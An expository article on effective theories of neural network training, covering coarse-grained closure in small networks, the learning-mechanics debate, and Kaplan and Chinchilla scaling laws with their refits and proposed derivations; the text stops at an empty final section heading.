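# Effective theories of neural network behaviour: when a coarse description predicts what a network does

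## What a coarse description of a neural network has to do

An effective theory of a neural network uses a few coarse variables to predict something about the network without tracking all its parts. Neural networks are the programs behind language models, image generators and most other current AI systems, and the large ones contain hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, too many for anyone to follow one by one. Yet some facts about a network, especially its average error on the kind of data it trains on, depend in a regular way on a few quantities that a researcher can write down before training starts. It is much less settled whether the same is true of a network's abilities or of behaviour that bears on safety.

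### Parameters, loss and training

A neural network computes a function that turns input numbers, such as the pixels of a picture or a coded piece of text, into output numbers. It is made of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the signals that reach it, compares the sum with a threshold and passes on a result. The weights and thresholds are the network's parameters. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, Roberts and Yaida write the function as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the long list of parameters. Changing θ changes the output for a given input.

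Training starts from random parameters and adjusts them so as to lower the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the wanted ones. For a language model the loss is the average surprise at the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter alone grew a little. Gradient descent moves every parameter a short way against its slope,

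θ_next = θ − η·∇L(θ),

where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Then it does the same again, thousands of times or more. Theorists often let the step shrink towards zero, so that the parameters glide instead of hopping. They call this gradient flow, and the exact results below assume it.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that nothing in training is hidden, since engineers wrote the update rule and can record every weight and gradient. Training is hard to understand because it is complex. Billions of parameters interact through a nonlinear function, on data that nobody knows how to characterise simply.

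### Fitted laws and derived theories

Gases pose a similar problem. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, but the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, gives the pressure P from just the volume V, the amount of gas n and the temperature T, with one fixed constant R. The coarse variables that an effective theory keeps make up its macrostate. Here they are P, V, n and T, and the law ignores the positions of the molecules. The law holds only within a certain regime. It fails near the point where the gas condenses, and at very high pressure, because real molecules take up room and attract each other.

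Émile Clapeyron put the law together in 1834 from older measurements by Boyle and others, and the derivation from moving molecules came about two decades later. Roberts and Yaida describe the same order of discovery for steam engines, where engineers and physicists first found the laws of thermodynamics by careful observation, and Maxwell, Boltzmann and Gibbs later showed how such laws arise from the statistics of very many particles.

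Researchers can reach a coarse description of a neural network by two routes, which Simon and colleagues call "top-down" and "bottom-up". On the top-down route, they measure many networks and fit a curve, which is how the power laws for final loss began. On the bottom-up route, they start from the training equations and work out what follows. The choice of route affects how far a prediction can be trusted. A fitted curve is supported only within the range of the data, and any prediction outside that range is an extrapolation. A derived theory rests on assumptions that a reader can check before applying it, though they often describe networks that nobody would use in practice. Simon and colleagues also warn that most macroscopic quantities follow no simple formula, or at least do not seem to until somebody plots them against the right variable.

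The gas law is too simple a model for training because it relates quantities at a single moment, while a theory of training has to predict what comes next. This requires closure, meaning that the present macrostate alone determines how the macrostate will change. If two networks agree on every coarse variable now but differ in those variables later, the macrostate is missing something that matters.

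### Two weights that give one output

*Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets three requirements for the macrostate. It must be sufficient, meaning that it contains whatever governs the next change in the outputs. It must also close, meaning that its own next change can be computed from its current value. Finally, it must stay small as the network grows, and its equations must settle into a stable form as the number of neurons in each layer increases.

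Their first example is about as small as a network can be. It has two weights, a and w, its output is u = a·w, and the wanted output is 2. With the loss ½(u − 2)², gradient flow gives

da/dt = −(u − 2)·w and dw/dt = −(u − 2)·a,

and so, by the product rule,

du/dt = −(u − 2)·(a² + w²).

The weights a = 1, w = 1 and the weights a = 2, w = ½ both give an output of 1 and the same loss. But the output begins to rise at a rate of a² + w², which is 2 for the even pair and 4.25 for the uneven pair. Solving the equations shows that the even pair reaches an output of 1.9 after about 0.74 units of time, and the uneven pair after about 0.47. So even in this two-weight network, the output alone is not enough to predict training.

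Wang and colleagues call the missing factor the learning operator, K. In larger networks, K is a table with an entry for each pair of inputs, which measures how much training on one input changes the output at the other. Under plain gradient flow, K is the tangent kernel, familiar from work on very wide networks. In the small example, K = a² + w², and it changes at the rate −4u(u − 2), which depends only on u. The pair (u, K) therefore closes, but it has two variables, as many as the network has weights.

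A cheaper repair exists. Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025), in *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks*, treat a network of the same form and use the fact that a² − w² never changes under gradient flow. Call this constant λ. A little algebra gives K = √(λ² + 4u²), and the output then obeys an equation of its own:

du/dt = −(u − 2)·√(λ² + 4u²).

λ is 0 for the even pair and 3.75 for the uneven pair, which gives rates of 2 and 4.25. So we can predict the later output from the current output and one other number, the value of λ at the start of training.

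Marcotte and colleagues show that a version of the trick works in networks of any depth built from ReLU neurons (whose output is zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it), for starting points arbitrarily close to any given one. The variables to track are then products of weights along the paths through the network. This removes only the redundancy among the weights, so a great many variables remain. *When Parameter Gradient Flows Close in Representation Space* (Tao, 2026) gives a more discouraging result for models that multiply two weight matrices, with a hidden layer wider than both the input and the output. If the starting weights come from any continuous random distribution, the chance that the product closes exactly is zero, except where the product is a single number, as in the example above. This condition is strict because it requires one rule that works for every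 possible loss. Tao leaves open whether the product might close approximately, or for one particular loss.

### Fifteen averages in place of 720 parameters

Unlike a network with only two weights, a larger network has many neurons of the same kind that one can average over. Wang and colleagues use this in a network of 240 ReLU neurons. Each neuron has an input weight w, a threshold term b and an output weight a, which makes 720 parameters, and the network's output is the average of a·max(w·x + b, 0) over the neurons. They train it on three inputs, −1, 0 and 1, with target outputs 0.65, −0.35 and 0.55.

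At any one input a neuron is either on or off. Wang and colleagues sort the neurons by their pattern across the three inputs, and the neurons in their example fall into three groups. Inside a group the errors push every neuron by the same rule,

da/dt = p·w + q·b, dw/dt = p·a, db/dt = q·a,

where p and q depend on the current errors and are common to the whole group. It follows that a product of two of these numbers, such as a·w, changes at a rate made up of other such products. Five averages per group are enough to close the system: those of a·w, a·b, w·b, a² + w² and a² + b². Three groups give 15 variables, and the outputs at the three inputs, as well as K, are simple functions of them.

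Wang and colleagues then solved the full 720 equations and the 15 coarse ones separately. The outputs agreed to about one part in 10¹³, roughly the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic. An approximation that holds K at its starting value drifted steadily away from these outputs because K changed during training.

The 15 equations follow from the 720 by algebra, so the agreement confirms the algebra but does not test a forecast that could have failed. The conditions are also narrow: training is continuous and uses all the data at every moment, the run is short, and no neuron switches on or off at any of the three inputs during the run. A neuron that switches moves to another group, and the averages do not show which neuron is about to switch. Wang and colleagues do not claim a closure of this kind for smooth neurons such as GELU, which are common in language models.

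Still, the example meets the hardest requirement, which is to stay small: the same 15 equations hold at every width. Over six widths from 60 to 1,920 neurons, with 36 random starts at each, the distance between a real network's outputs and those of an idealised infinite population shrank as the width to the power −0.50. This matches the theoretical exponent of −½, which means that quadrupling the number of neurons halves the distance.

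### Why a description has to choose

The 15 averages fix the network's output at three inputs, but not necessarily at others, such as x = 0.5. Wang and colleagues show how many variables it takes to describe the output exactly at every possible input, for a regular family of these networks in which all input weights are positive. The graph of such a network is a chain of straight segments, and each neuron contributes one bend. The bend's position and its change of slope can vary independently, so each neuron contributes two independent numbers, compared with its three parameters. Any smooth and exact description of the whole function therefore needs at least two thirds as many variables as the network has parameters, which is 480 for a network of 240 neurons and proportionally more for a wider one. The description can omit only one number per neuron, because scaling one weight up and the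 others down leaves the function unchanged.

The proof concerns exact descriptions, and an approximate one might be much shorter. Still, a fairly general lesson for theory building is that a macrostate can be small only if it leaves out most of the function, so the theorist has to choose which part to predict. Average loss is a favourable choice because it pools a vast number of examples, and the peculiarities of single examples largely cancel. Averaging gives no obvious help in predicting whether any request at all will draw dangerous instructions from a model, because that depends on the extremes of the function.

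### Learning mechanics and its sceptics

Simon and his co-authors believe that partial descriptions of this kind are developing into a science, which they propose to call "learning mechanics". It would study how training unfolds, describe coarse aggregates, and prioritize accurate average-case predictions over worst-case guarantees.

The case rests on five bodies of work. The first is exact solutions of simplified networks. A network without nonlinear responses, for example, learns the strongest components of its task first and the weaker ones later, and real networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones. The second is infinite limits, which make other problems tractable, much as the gas law follows from a limit of infinitely many particles and still describes a finite amount of gas. The third is simple empirical laws for the loss and its curvature. The fourth is a theory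 of hyperparameters, the settings an engineer chooses before training. The fifth is evidence that different systems behave similarly. Image generators with different designs can produce nearly the same picture from the same random noise, which hints at a common and perhaps simple cause.

This is good evidence that training shows lawful behaviour, but weaker evidence that a finished theory is near, since nobody can yet derive the exponents of the loss power laws from first principles across realistic cases. Nearly all of the evidence concerns losses, weights, internal representations and training settings, and very little concerns how a trained model will respond to a request.

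Sceptics argue that people care about a model's high-level behaviour, and that a theory of training is too fine-grained to capture it. Simon and colleagues reply that researchers can study deep learning at several levels, as they do living things. Their own subject, learning mechanics, would be the physics. Mechanistic interpretability, the search for features and circuits inside a trained network, would be the biology. The study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals would be the psychology. They place learning mechanics furthest from the psychology, with interpretability as the link between the two.

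LawrenceC (2026), in the forum post *Quick Paper Review*, was not convinced by the paper. LawrenceC found the paper's case that there will be some theory stronger than its case that the theory will be broad or useful, but rated even the first only a "maybe". LawrenceC says the one clear practical success of learning mechanics so far is in scaling hyperparameters, and that engineers could have found those rules by experiment or with toy models. LawrenceC also sees no hope of using learning mechanics to understand the algorithms that a particular network has learned, let alone to audit that network, but has since become slightly more positive about one strand of the work, on very wide networks. A reader's comment under the review points out that almost anything will behave like a gas in the right conditions, but the strength at which a piece of metal fractures can depend on the details of that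 piece. Whether a dangerous behaviour is more like the gas or the fracture is an open question.

The reply about levels divides the work between fields, but it does not show that results at one level will carry up to the next, and in biology they often do not. The objection applies mainly to derived theories, though. Researchers can also fit a regularity directly to behaviour without accounting for the underlying weights, just as Clapeyron had a usable gas law before anyone had derived it from molecules. Without a derivation, however, they cannot tell in advance where the regularity will stop holding.

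Singular learning theory, which builds on Sumio Watanabe's mathematics, is another attempt to derive predictive laws of training from first principles. It takes a Bayesian view and treats learning as a series of phase transitions governed by the geometry of the loss.

### Four questions for any coarse description

Claims that a behaviour is "predictable" can vary widely in strength, so it helps to ask the same questions about each one.

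1. Which variables does the description keep? They may be quantities that an engineer sets in advance, such as model size, or ones that somebody has to measure on a trained model, and only those set in advance allow a forecast before the money is spent.

2. In what regime does it hold? For the 15 averages the answer was three inputs, continuous training and no switching neurons. Fitted laws have limits as well, but often nobody has written them down.

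3. What does it predict? An average over many examples, a score on one test and the chance of a rare event are very different targets, and success with one is weak evidence about the others.

4. Did anyone test it outside the fit? A curve with enough free constants will pass through almost any set of points. A forecast about a larger model, or a later stage of training, counts for much more if researchers write it down first and check it afterwards.

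## Final loss as a power law in model size, data and compute

Fitted laws for neural networks have worked best for one quantity, a language model's loss at the end of training. This loss falls roughly as a power law, a relation of the form y = a·x^b, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The exponent b sets how fast y changes as x grows. When x measures the scale of training, researchers call the fitted formula a scaling law.

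Joel Hestness and colleagues reported in 2017 that error falls as a power law of scale in several fields, language among them. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, then measured the effect for transformers, the network design behind most current language models. Their models ran from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. When only one resource was scarce, the loss followed one of three laws:

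L ∝ N^(−0.076), L ∝ D^(−0.095), L ∝ C^(−0.050).

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the compute, or the number of arithmetic operations in training. The exponents are small, so the loss falls slowly as these quantities grow. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95. The shape of the network mattered much less than its size. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

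### One formula with five constants

A pure power law cannot hold for ever, because it would eventually bring the loss to zero, and nobody can predict every next word of a text with certainty. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore added a floor. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

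L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, and corresponds to the randomness of text. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and it would remain even if a network of that size were perfectly trained. The third is the loss added by stopping after D tokens, when the network has seen only a sample of text and taken a limited number of steps. The constants E, A, B, α and β come from the fit.

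The formula matters to engineers because, with a fixed amount of compute, they must train a larger model on fewer tokens. For each token, the network does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more operations per parameter to compute the gradient. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes C ≈ 6ND operations.

To find the compute-optimal model, the one with the lowest loss for its compute, replace D by C/(6N) and look for the N at which the loss stops falling. Setting the derivative to zero gives

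α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β.

In words, the budget is well spent when one per cent more parameters would lower the loss exactly as much as one per cent more data. Solving for N and D gives

N* = G·(C/6)^a and D* = (1/G)·(C/6)^b,

with a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, a and b are both ½, and a hundredfold budget calls for ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. The part of the loss above E then falls as C to the power −αβ/(α + β).

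### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) = 5.88 × 10²³ operations. The best published constants for their data come from the refit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024): E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

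With these constants a is 0.513 and G is about 0.12. The formulas give N* ≈ 73 billion parameters and D* ≈ 1.34 trillion tokens, or about 18 tokens per parameter, very close to the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built. The predicted loss is

1.8172 + 0.0803 + 0.0764 = 1.9739.

A loss of 1.97 means that the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of e^(−1.97), about 14 per cent. At the floor E, that probability would be about 16 per cent. Ten times the compute would remove a third of the loss above the floor but lower the total loss by less than 3 per cent.

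DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The same constants predict a loss of 2.000 for Gopher, with a data penalty of 0.132 and a size penalty of 0.050. A model with the best mix of size and data would need only about half of Gopher's compute to match its loss. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. This result tested an extrapolation, at least for one of the team's three methods, whose training runs stopped at 3 × 10²¹ operations, almost 200 times below Gopher's budget. But it tested the recommended model size more directly than the predicted loss.

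The optimum is also very flat. A model half the optimal size, trained on twice the data, would have a predicted loss only 0.005 higher. An optimal run could match that loss with only about 15 per cent less compute, so a wrong choice of size wastes fairly little. The flatness also makes the best size hard to locate, because a small error in the measured losses can move the estimated minimum a long way.

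### Why two teams gave opposite advice

Kaplan and colleagues found that the optimal model size grows with compute as N* ∝ C^0.73. For a tenfold increase in compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as many tokens, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the two exponents give model sizes that differ by a factor of five. Developers followed the earlier advice for two years and, according to the later fit, trained models that were much too large for their data.

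Kaplan's advice to put nearly all extra compute into parameters came from a fit to the course of training, separate from the fits that gave the exponents for data and parameters. In it, the extra loss from stopping early shrank as the number of steps to the power −0.76, so steeply that a little more training seemed enough. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the other two exponents alone seem to support adding data instead, because the exponent for data, 0.095, is larger than the one for parameters.

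Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate schedule. Engineers usually lower the learning rate over the course of a run, but Kaplan's team used one long schedule for every run, which puts short runs at a disadvantage. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They first reproduced Kaplan's result, then changed one thing at a time. On one of their two datasets, the exponent a moved as follows.

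| Change, added to those above it | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up, before Kaplan's own later correction | 0.835 |
| Count the compute of the network's last layer | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warmup, the opening stretch in which the learning rate rises | 0.602 |
| Lower the learning rate on a schedule matched to each run | 0.571 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and optimiser for each model size (with a constant learning rate) | 0.497 |

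The learning-rate schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues suspected made little difference. The warmup mattered more, because it lasted 1.57 billion tokens whatever the size of the model, which is longer than the smallest models should have trained in total. The last layer, which turns the network's internal signals into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, uses little of the compute in a large model but most of it in a tiny one. Leaving this layer out of the count understated the compute by roughly 10 per cent for the larger models and 90 per cent for the smallest.

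Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute more of the discrepancy to how parameters were counted. Kaplan's team had left out the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers. Pearce and Song assumed Hoffmann's formula was correct, recalculated it without embeddings, and simulated models as small as Kaplan's. A power law fitted to the simulated results had an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five tiny models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

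Both explanations attribute the error by Kaplan's team partly to the use of small models, though they weight the causes differently. In Pearce and Song's analysis, the relation between compute and non-embedding parameters at that scale curves gently on logarithmic axes, so it is not a power law, but a short stretch of it looks straight. A straight line therefore fitted Kaplan's data very well but gave the wrong slope for larger models.

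Leaving out the floor E had a similar effect. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly all studies that fit a pure power law find that loss falls as compute to the power of about −0.05. With the floor subtracted, the constants in the worked example give an exponent of −0.18. Both fits can describe the same models over a limited range, but they give very different predictions of the loss far beyond it.

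### What the refit found

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best model size in three ways. The two simpler methods supported about 20 tokens per parameter, but fitting the full formula gave about 70.

Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original measurements, so they recovered them from a published figure by reading the position and colour of each dot. They fitted the same formula again to 240 of these points, which corrected the published constants. The corrected formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in agreement with the simpler methods.

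The paper made two mistakes. It rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, and because D is so large, this inflates the data penalty by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program also stopped before it reached the best values because the team had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. The early stop also explains why the paper gave a strangely narrow range for a, between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs.

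Their fit estimates some constants much more precisely than others. The exponent a is 0.51 ± 0.02, but B is 2,085 ± 1,293, because a change in B can almost cancel a change in β within the range of the data. The formula is therefore more reliable for deciding how to divide a budget than the uncertainty in its individual constants would suggest, but anyone who reads a deeper meaning into those constants should be careful. There are also small unexplained discrepancies in the inputs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) recounted the parameters of Hoffmann's models with the standard formula and found that the published figures for some of the smaller models were about 7 per cent higher than the recounted ones.

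### Forecasts checked against larger runs

The best-known forecast of a loss dates from 2023. OpenAI wanted to know how GPT-4 would turn out, because a model of that size is too expensive to tune by trial and error. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), its engineers trained much smaller models by the same method, none with more than one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted

L(C) = a·C^b + c.

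OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the large run began, using no partial results from it. The target was the loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. The final loss was very close to the predicted curve. This was a proper test of a coarse description because the run was far outside the fitted range. However, it was a single run by a team that had built its whole training system to behave predictably across scales, and the forecast extrapolated one recipe without testing other mixes of N and D.

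Predicting the whole surface L(N, D) is harder. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, fitted the formula to only the lower-compute runs in Hoffmann's data and tested it on runs that used up to 50 times as much compute. The formula had described all the runs well when it was fitted to all of them, but its forecasts for the held-out runs were noticeably worse, and the errors grew with the gap in compute.

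Li and Maddison's replacement for Hoffmann's formula predicts loss from the number of parameters, the number of update steps, and the batch size, which is how much text the network processes before each step. Hoffmann's formula predicts the same loss for a thousand large steps as for ten thousand small ones if the total number of tokens is equal. The new model adds a term for the noise of small batches. On a family of models with up to 2 billion parameters, it predicted losses better than Hoffmann's formula at up to 1,000 times the compute of the runs it was fitted to. It has more constants, which make it easier to fit known data, but they give no such advantage here because the test used runs held out of the fit.

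In the most popular fitting method, engineers train models of several sizes on the same compute budget, plot loss against the logarithm of size, fit a parabola and take its lowest point as the best size. They repeat this for several budgets and extrapolate. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, show that this gives a wrong answer even on noise-free data whenever α and β differ. The true curve is then steeper on one side, so the lowest point of a symmetrical parabola is slightly off. The shift in log size is the same at every budget, so the method gets the exponent right but the model size wrong by a constant factor.

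With Hoffmann's constants and a wide range of sizes, the shift is only about 4 per cent. The error is larger in real experiments because engineers often fail to centre their trial sizes on the optimum. Czech and colleagues applied the method to data published for Meta's Llama 3 and extrapolated to the budget of its largest version, 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The method overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60 per cent. Because loss changes little near the optimum, this wasted only 6.5 per cent of the compute, worth about 1.4 million dollars (plausible range 0.4 to 2.9 million).

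Their remedy is to fit the full formula in two stages. For any given α and β, the loss is a weighted sum of 1, 1/N^α and 1/D^β, so linear algebra finds the best E, A and B at once. The program then has to search only over α and β, which is easy to do exhaustively and avoids the kind of stopping too soon that spoiled the original fit.

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, would drop the formula altogether. The formula has a single data exponent, β, but when they fitted a separate curve for each model size in Hoffmann's data, the exponent varied from about 0.3 to 0.6. A small neural network trained to predict the loss from N and D had about half the formula's error on runs left out at random. Those runs lie among the ones in the fit, so the result shows that the formula misses some detail within the data, but not that a neural network would forecast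 better at a hundred times the compute.

### Where the power law might come from

Apart from marking the limits of the law, a derivation could tell engineers whether they can improve the exponent. There are several candidates. Two of them rest on one piece of arithmetic. Suppose that a task consists of many separate pieces, and that failing to learn piece number n adds P/n^p to the loss, with p greater than 1. A network that has learned the first N pieces still pays for the rest, and these add up to about

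P / ((p − 1)·N^(p−1)).

A power law among the pieces has become a power law in the loss, with an exponent smaller by one.

In the spectral account, which includes Li and Maddison's model, the pieces are independent patterns in the data, sorted by strength. The model treats each parameter as a direction in which the network can improve, so N parameters cover the N strongest directions and α = p − 1. The network learns the nth strongest direction at a speed proportional to n^(−q), so after K steps it has learned roughly the first K^(1/q) directions. The remaining penalty falls as K^(−(p − 1)/q), so β = (p − 1)/q. Both terms of Hoffmann's formula therefore follow from two assumptions about the spectrum.

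Researchers have found power-law spectra in natural images and in the curvature of language models' loss, so the assumptions are reasonable. The accurate forecasts also support the account, but Li and Maddison choose p and q to fit measured losses, rather than measuring them in the data and then predicting the loss. Many other theories of this kind also assume a fixed set of patterns, while a language model learns its own as it trains.

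In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose instead that the pieces are skills or facts that a network either has or lacks. If the kth most useful skill helps in a share of cases proportional to k^(−(α+1)), and networks learn the most useful skills first, then summing over the skills not yet learned gives a loss that falls as n^(−α), where n is the number learned. If each skill takes a fixed number of parameters, the exponent for model size is α. If a network needs some minimum number of examples to learn a skill, the rarest skill it can learn from D examples has rank n ∝ D^(1/(α+1)), so the exponent for data is α/(α+1).

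Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd number of ones. Networks learned each subtask suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly as a power law.

The evidence from real language models was weaker. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 next-token predictions of a small model by which parameters each would change in training, and treated each group as a skill. They expected the group sizes to fall with a slope of −1.08 and measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The expected slope came from a pure power law, and Barkeshli and colleagues found that adding the floor E nearly doubles the exponent for the same family of models. That would bring the expected slope closer to the measured one, but the measurement is too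 uncertain to show which expected slope is right. Most tokens also became easier to predict at several model sizes rather than at just one, so most predictions would have to draw on many skills.

The simple version of the theory fails a stricter test, which is the relation between the two exponents. Given the size exponent of 0.348 in the worked example, it predicts a data exponent of 0.258, but the refit gives 0.366. Its prediction is also too small for Kaplan's exponents. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise finds that the theory does well on model size but usually predicts too small an exponent for the number of training steps.

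A power law can also be derived from geometry. Suppose each data item consists of many numbers, but the data varies in only d independent ways. A network with N parameters can divide this d-dimensional space into about N cells, each with a width proportional to N^(−1/d). If the network makes a linear approximation to a smooth function inside each cell, its error is proportional to the width squared, and its squared error is proportional to N^(−4/d). Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan developed an argument of this kind, in which data of higher dimension gives a smaller exponent. Taken literally, an exponent of 0.348 implies about 11 dimensions and Kaplan's 0.076 implies about 53, so the estimated dimension depends heavily on whether the fit includes E. Barkeshli and colleagues object that text consists of separate tokens and has no obvious smooth space to divide.

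*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) applies geometry to the network's internal signals instead. A network represents each feature, such as a word or a concept, as a direction in a space whose dimension m is the network's width. At most m directions can be at right angles to one another, but a language model represents more than 50,000 tokens with a few thousand dimensions at most. The features must therefore share neurons, which is called superposition, and their directions overlap. When one feature is active, the network picks up faint false signals of others. The average squared overlap between many directions packed into m dimensions is about 1/m, and the loss from this interference falls as 1/m too.

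Liu and colleagues tested the idea in a small network that had to compress its input and reconstruct it. They controlled the amount of sharing by changing how strongly training pulled the weights towards zero. When the network kept only the most frequent features, the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, as the tail sum suggests. When it represented all the features, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of frequency patterns.

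Four families of openly available language models showed heavy sharing, and their loss scaled with width m as m^(−0.91 ± 0.04). This also roughly agrees with Hoffmann's law. If the ratio of depth to width stays fixed, the number of parameters N grows as m³, so a loss proportional to 1/m is proportional to N^(−1/3), and 1/3 is close to the measured exponent of 0.348. The agreement is encouraging, but matching exponents do not prove a cause. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the measurements concern the network's last layer and do not identify what limits the loss in the other layers. A better test would change the width or the feature statistics and check whether interference predicts the change in loss.

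### Power laws without power laws in the data

Many of these accounts assume some power law in the data. Language has plenty of them. For example, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one over its rank. To test whether such a pattern is necessary, Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next step of random walks on a random network of 8,192 points and about 50,000 links. Neither the links nor the walks contain any power law.

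The loss still followed a power law, with an exponent of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data, and a power law fitted the results much better than an exponential curve. A power law in the loss therefore does not prove that the data contains one. Part of the result is unsurprising, since counting how often one point follows another gives a loss that approaches its floor as 1/D. The exponential is also only one possible alternative, and the comparison covered a limited range of sizes.

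They then used text that was progressively closer to real language. When each token depended only on the one before, the size exponent was 0.98. It fell to 0.55 for text written by a one-layer transformer and 0.50 for text written by a two-layer transformer, about the same as for real text in the same set-up. The data exponent stayed near 0.5 throughout. The structure of the data therefore affects the size exponent, even if power-law scaling does not require a power law in the data.

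How engineers set up the network also matters. When Barkeshli and colleagues trained on real text with the standard rules for scaling initial weights and learning rates, the exponent for model size was 0.35. With a newer set of rules it was about 0.5, although other settings also differed. They call the evidence preliminary, but if the difference holds for large models, no theory based on the data alone can be complete.

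### Predicting an exponent from text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, come closest to calculating an exponent in advance. They consider the case in which data is the only scarce resource, and need two facts about a body of text. The first is how much extra context helps to predict the next token. When an ideal reader sees the previous n tokens, the gap between the remaining uncertainty and its floor shrinks as n^(−g). The second is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance. They find that it falls roughly as n^(−c) for tokens n apart.

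The argument then takes three steps:

1. A sample of D tokens contains random noise of size D^(−1/2). A link between tokens n apart stands out from the noise only if n^(−c) is larger than that.
2. The greatest distance at which the network can learn anything useful is therefore n* ∝ D^(1/(2c)).
3. If the network quickly makes good use of everything within that distance, its loss above the floor is (n*)^(−g), or D^(−g/(2c)).

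Cagnetta and colleagues measured g = 0.325 and c = 0.88 for TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. The prediction for a set of Wikipedia articles was 0.141. They then trained transformers on growing portions of each collection. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions within the error bars over most of the range, with no constant adjusted to make them agree. The loss curves for different context lengths also fell on one line when rescaled as the theory predicts.

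This is a much stronger result than a match between two fitted numbers, but Cagnetta and colleagues had to estimate g from the losses of trained networks, because nobody can count every possible context in a large text. The estimate was the same for several network designs, which suggests that it describes the text rather than the networks. The useful distance in their experiments was only a few tens of tokens, while current models train on trillions of tokens and can read contexts of more than 100,000. The theory also does not predict the exponent for model size. Simon and colleagues consider the theory progress towards a general way of predicting exponents, which the field still lacks.

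### What the formula leaves out

Hoffmann's formula treats all tokens as equal and assumes that every token is new. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, a team at DeepSeek found in 2024 that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower when the data is better. Kaplan and colleagues had already shown that making a model larger helps less and less if the dataset stays fixed, and estimated that a model eight times as large needs about five times the data to avoid a penalty. Czech and colleagues list later formulas with extra terms for repeated data, data quality, mixtures of sources and numerical precision, which cover more conditions but have more constants to fit.

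Changing the training method usually means fitting the power law again. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* reports that newer optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into updates, reach the same loss as the standard one with 1.3 to 1.4 times less compute. By the constants in the worked example, using them with the same compute would reduce the loss above the floor by about 5 per cent. The exponents may stay the same even when the method changes more. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied models that refine many tokens together instead of writing from left to right. The best model size and amount of data still grew at equal rates, but these models needed 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as Hoffmann's rule prescribes, with a correspondingly smaller model.

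The compute-optimal rule also accounts only for training. A company that expects millions of people to use a model pays for every answer, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. Czech and colleagues observe that developers of small and medium-sized models deliberately train them on far more data than the optimum, and that the rule matters mainly for the largest models. Because the optimum is flat, moderate departures from it raise the loss only slightly, which makes the savings worthwhile.

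The largest omission is all training after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model to follow instructions, to give answers that people prefer and, through reinforcement learning, to solve problems. N, D and C describe only the first stage, and L measures only how well the model predicts text. Two copies of a model with the same pretraining loss can be trained differently afterwards, so that one refuses a dangerous request and the other complies.

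## Loss curves of different models that share one shape

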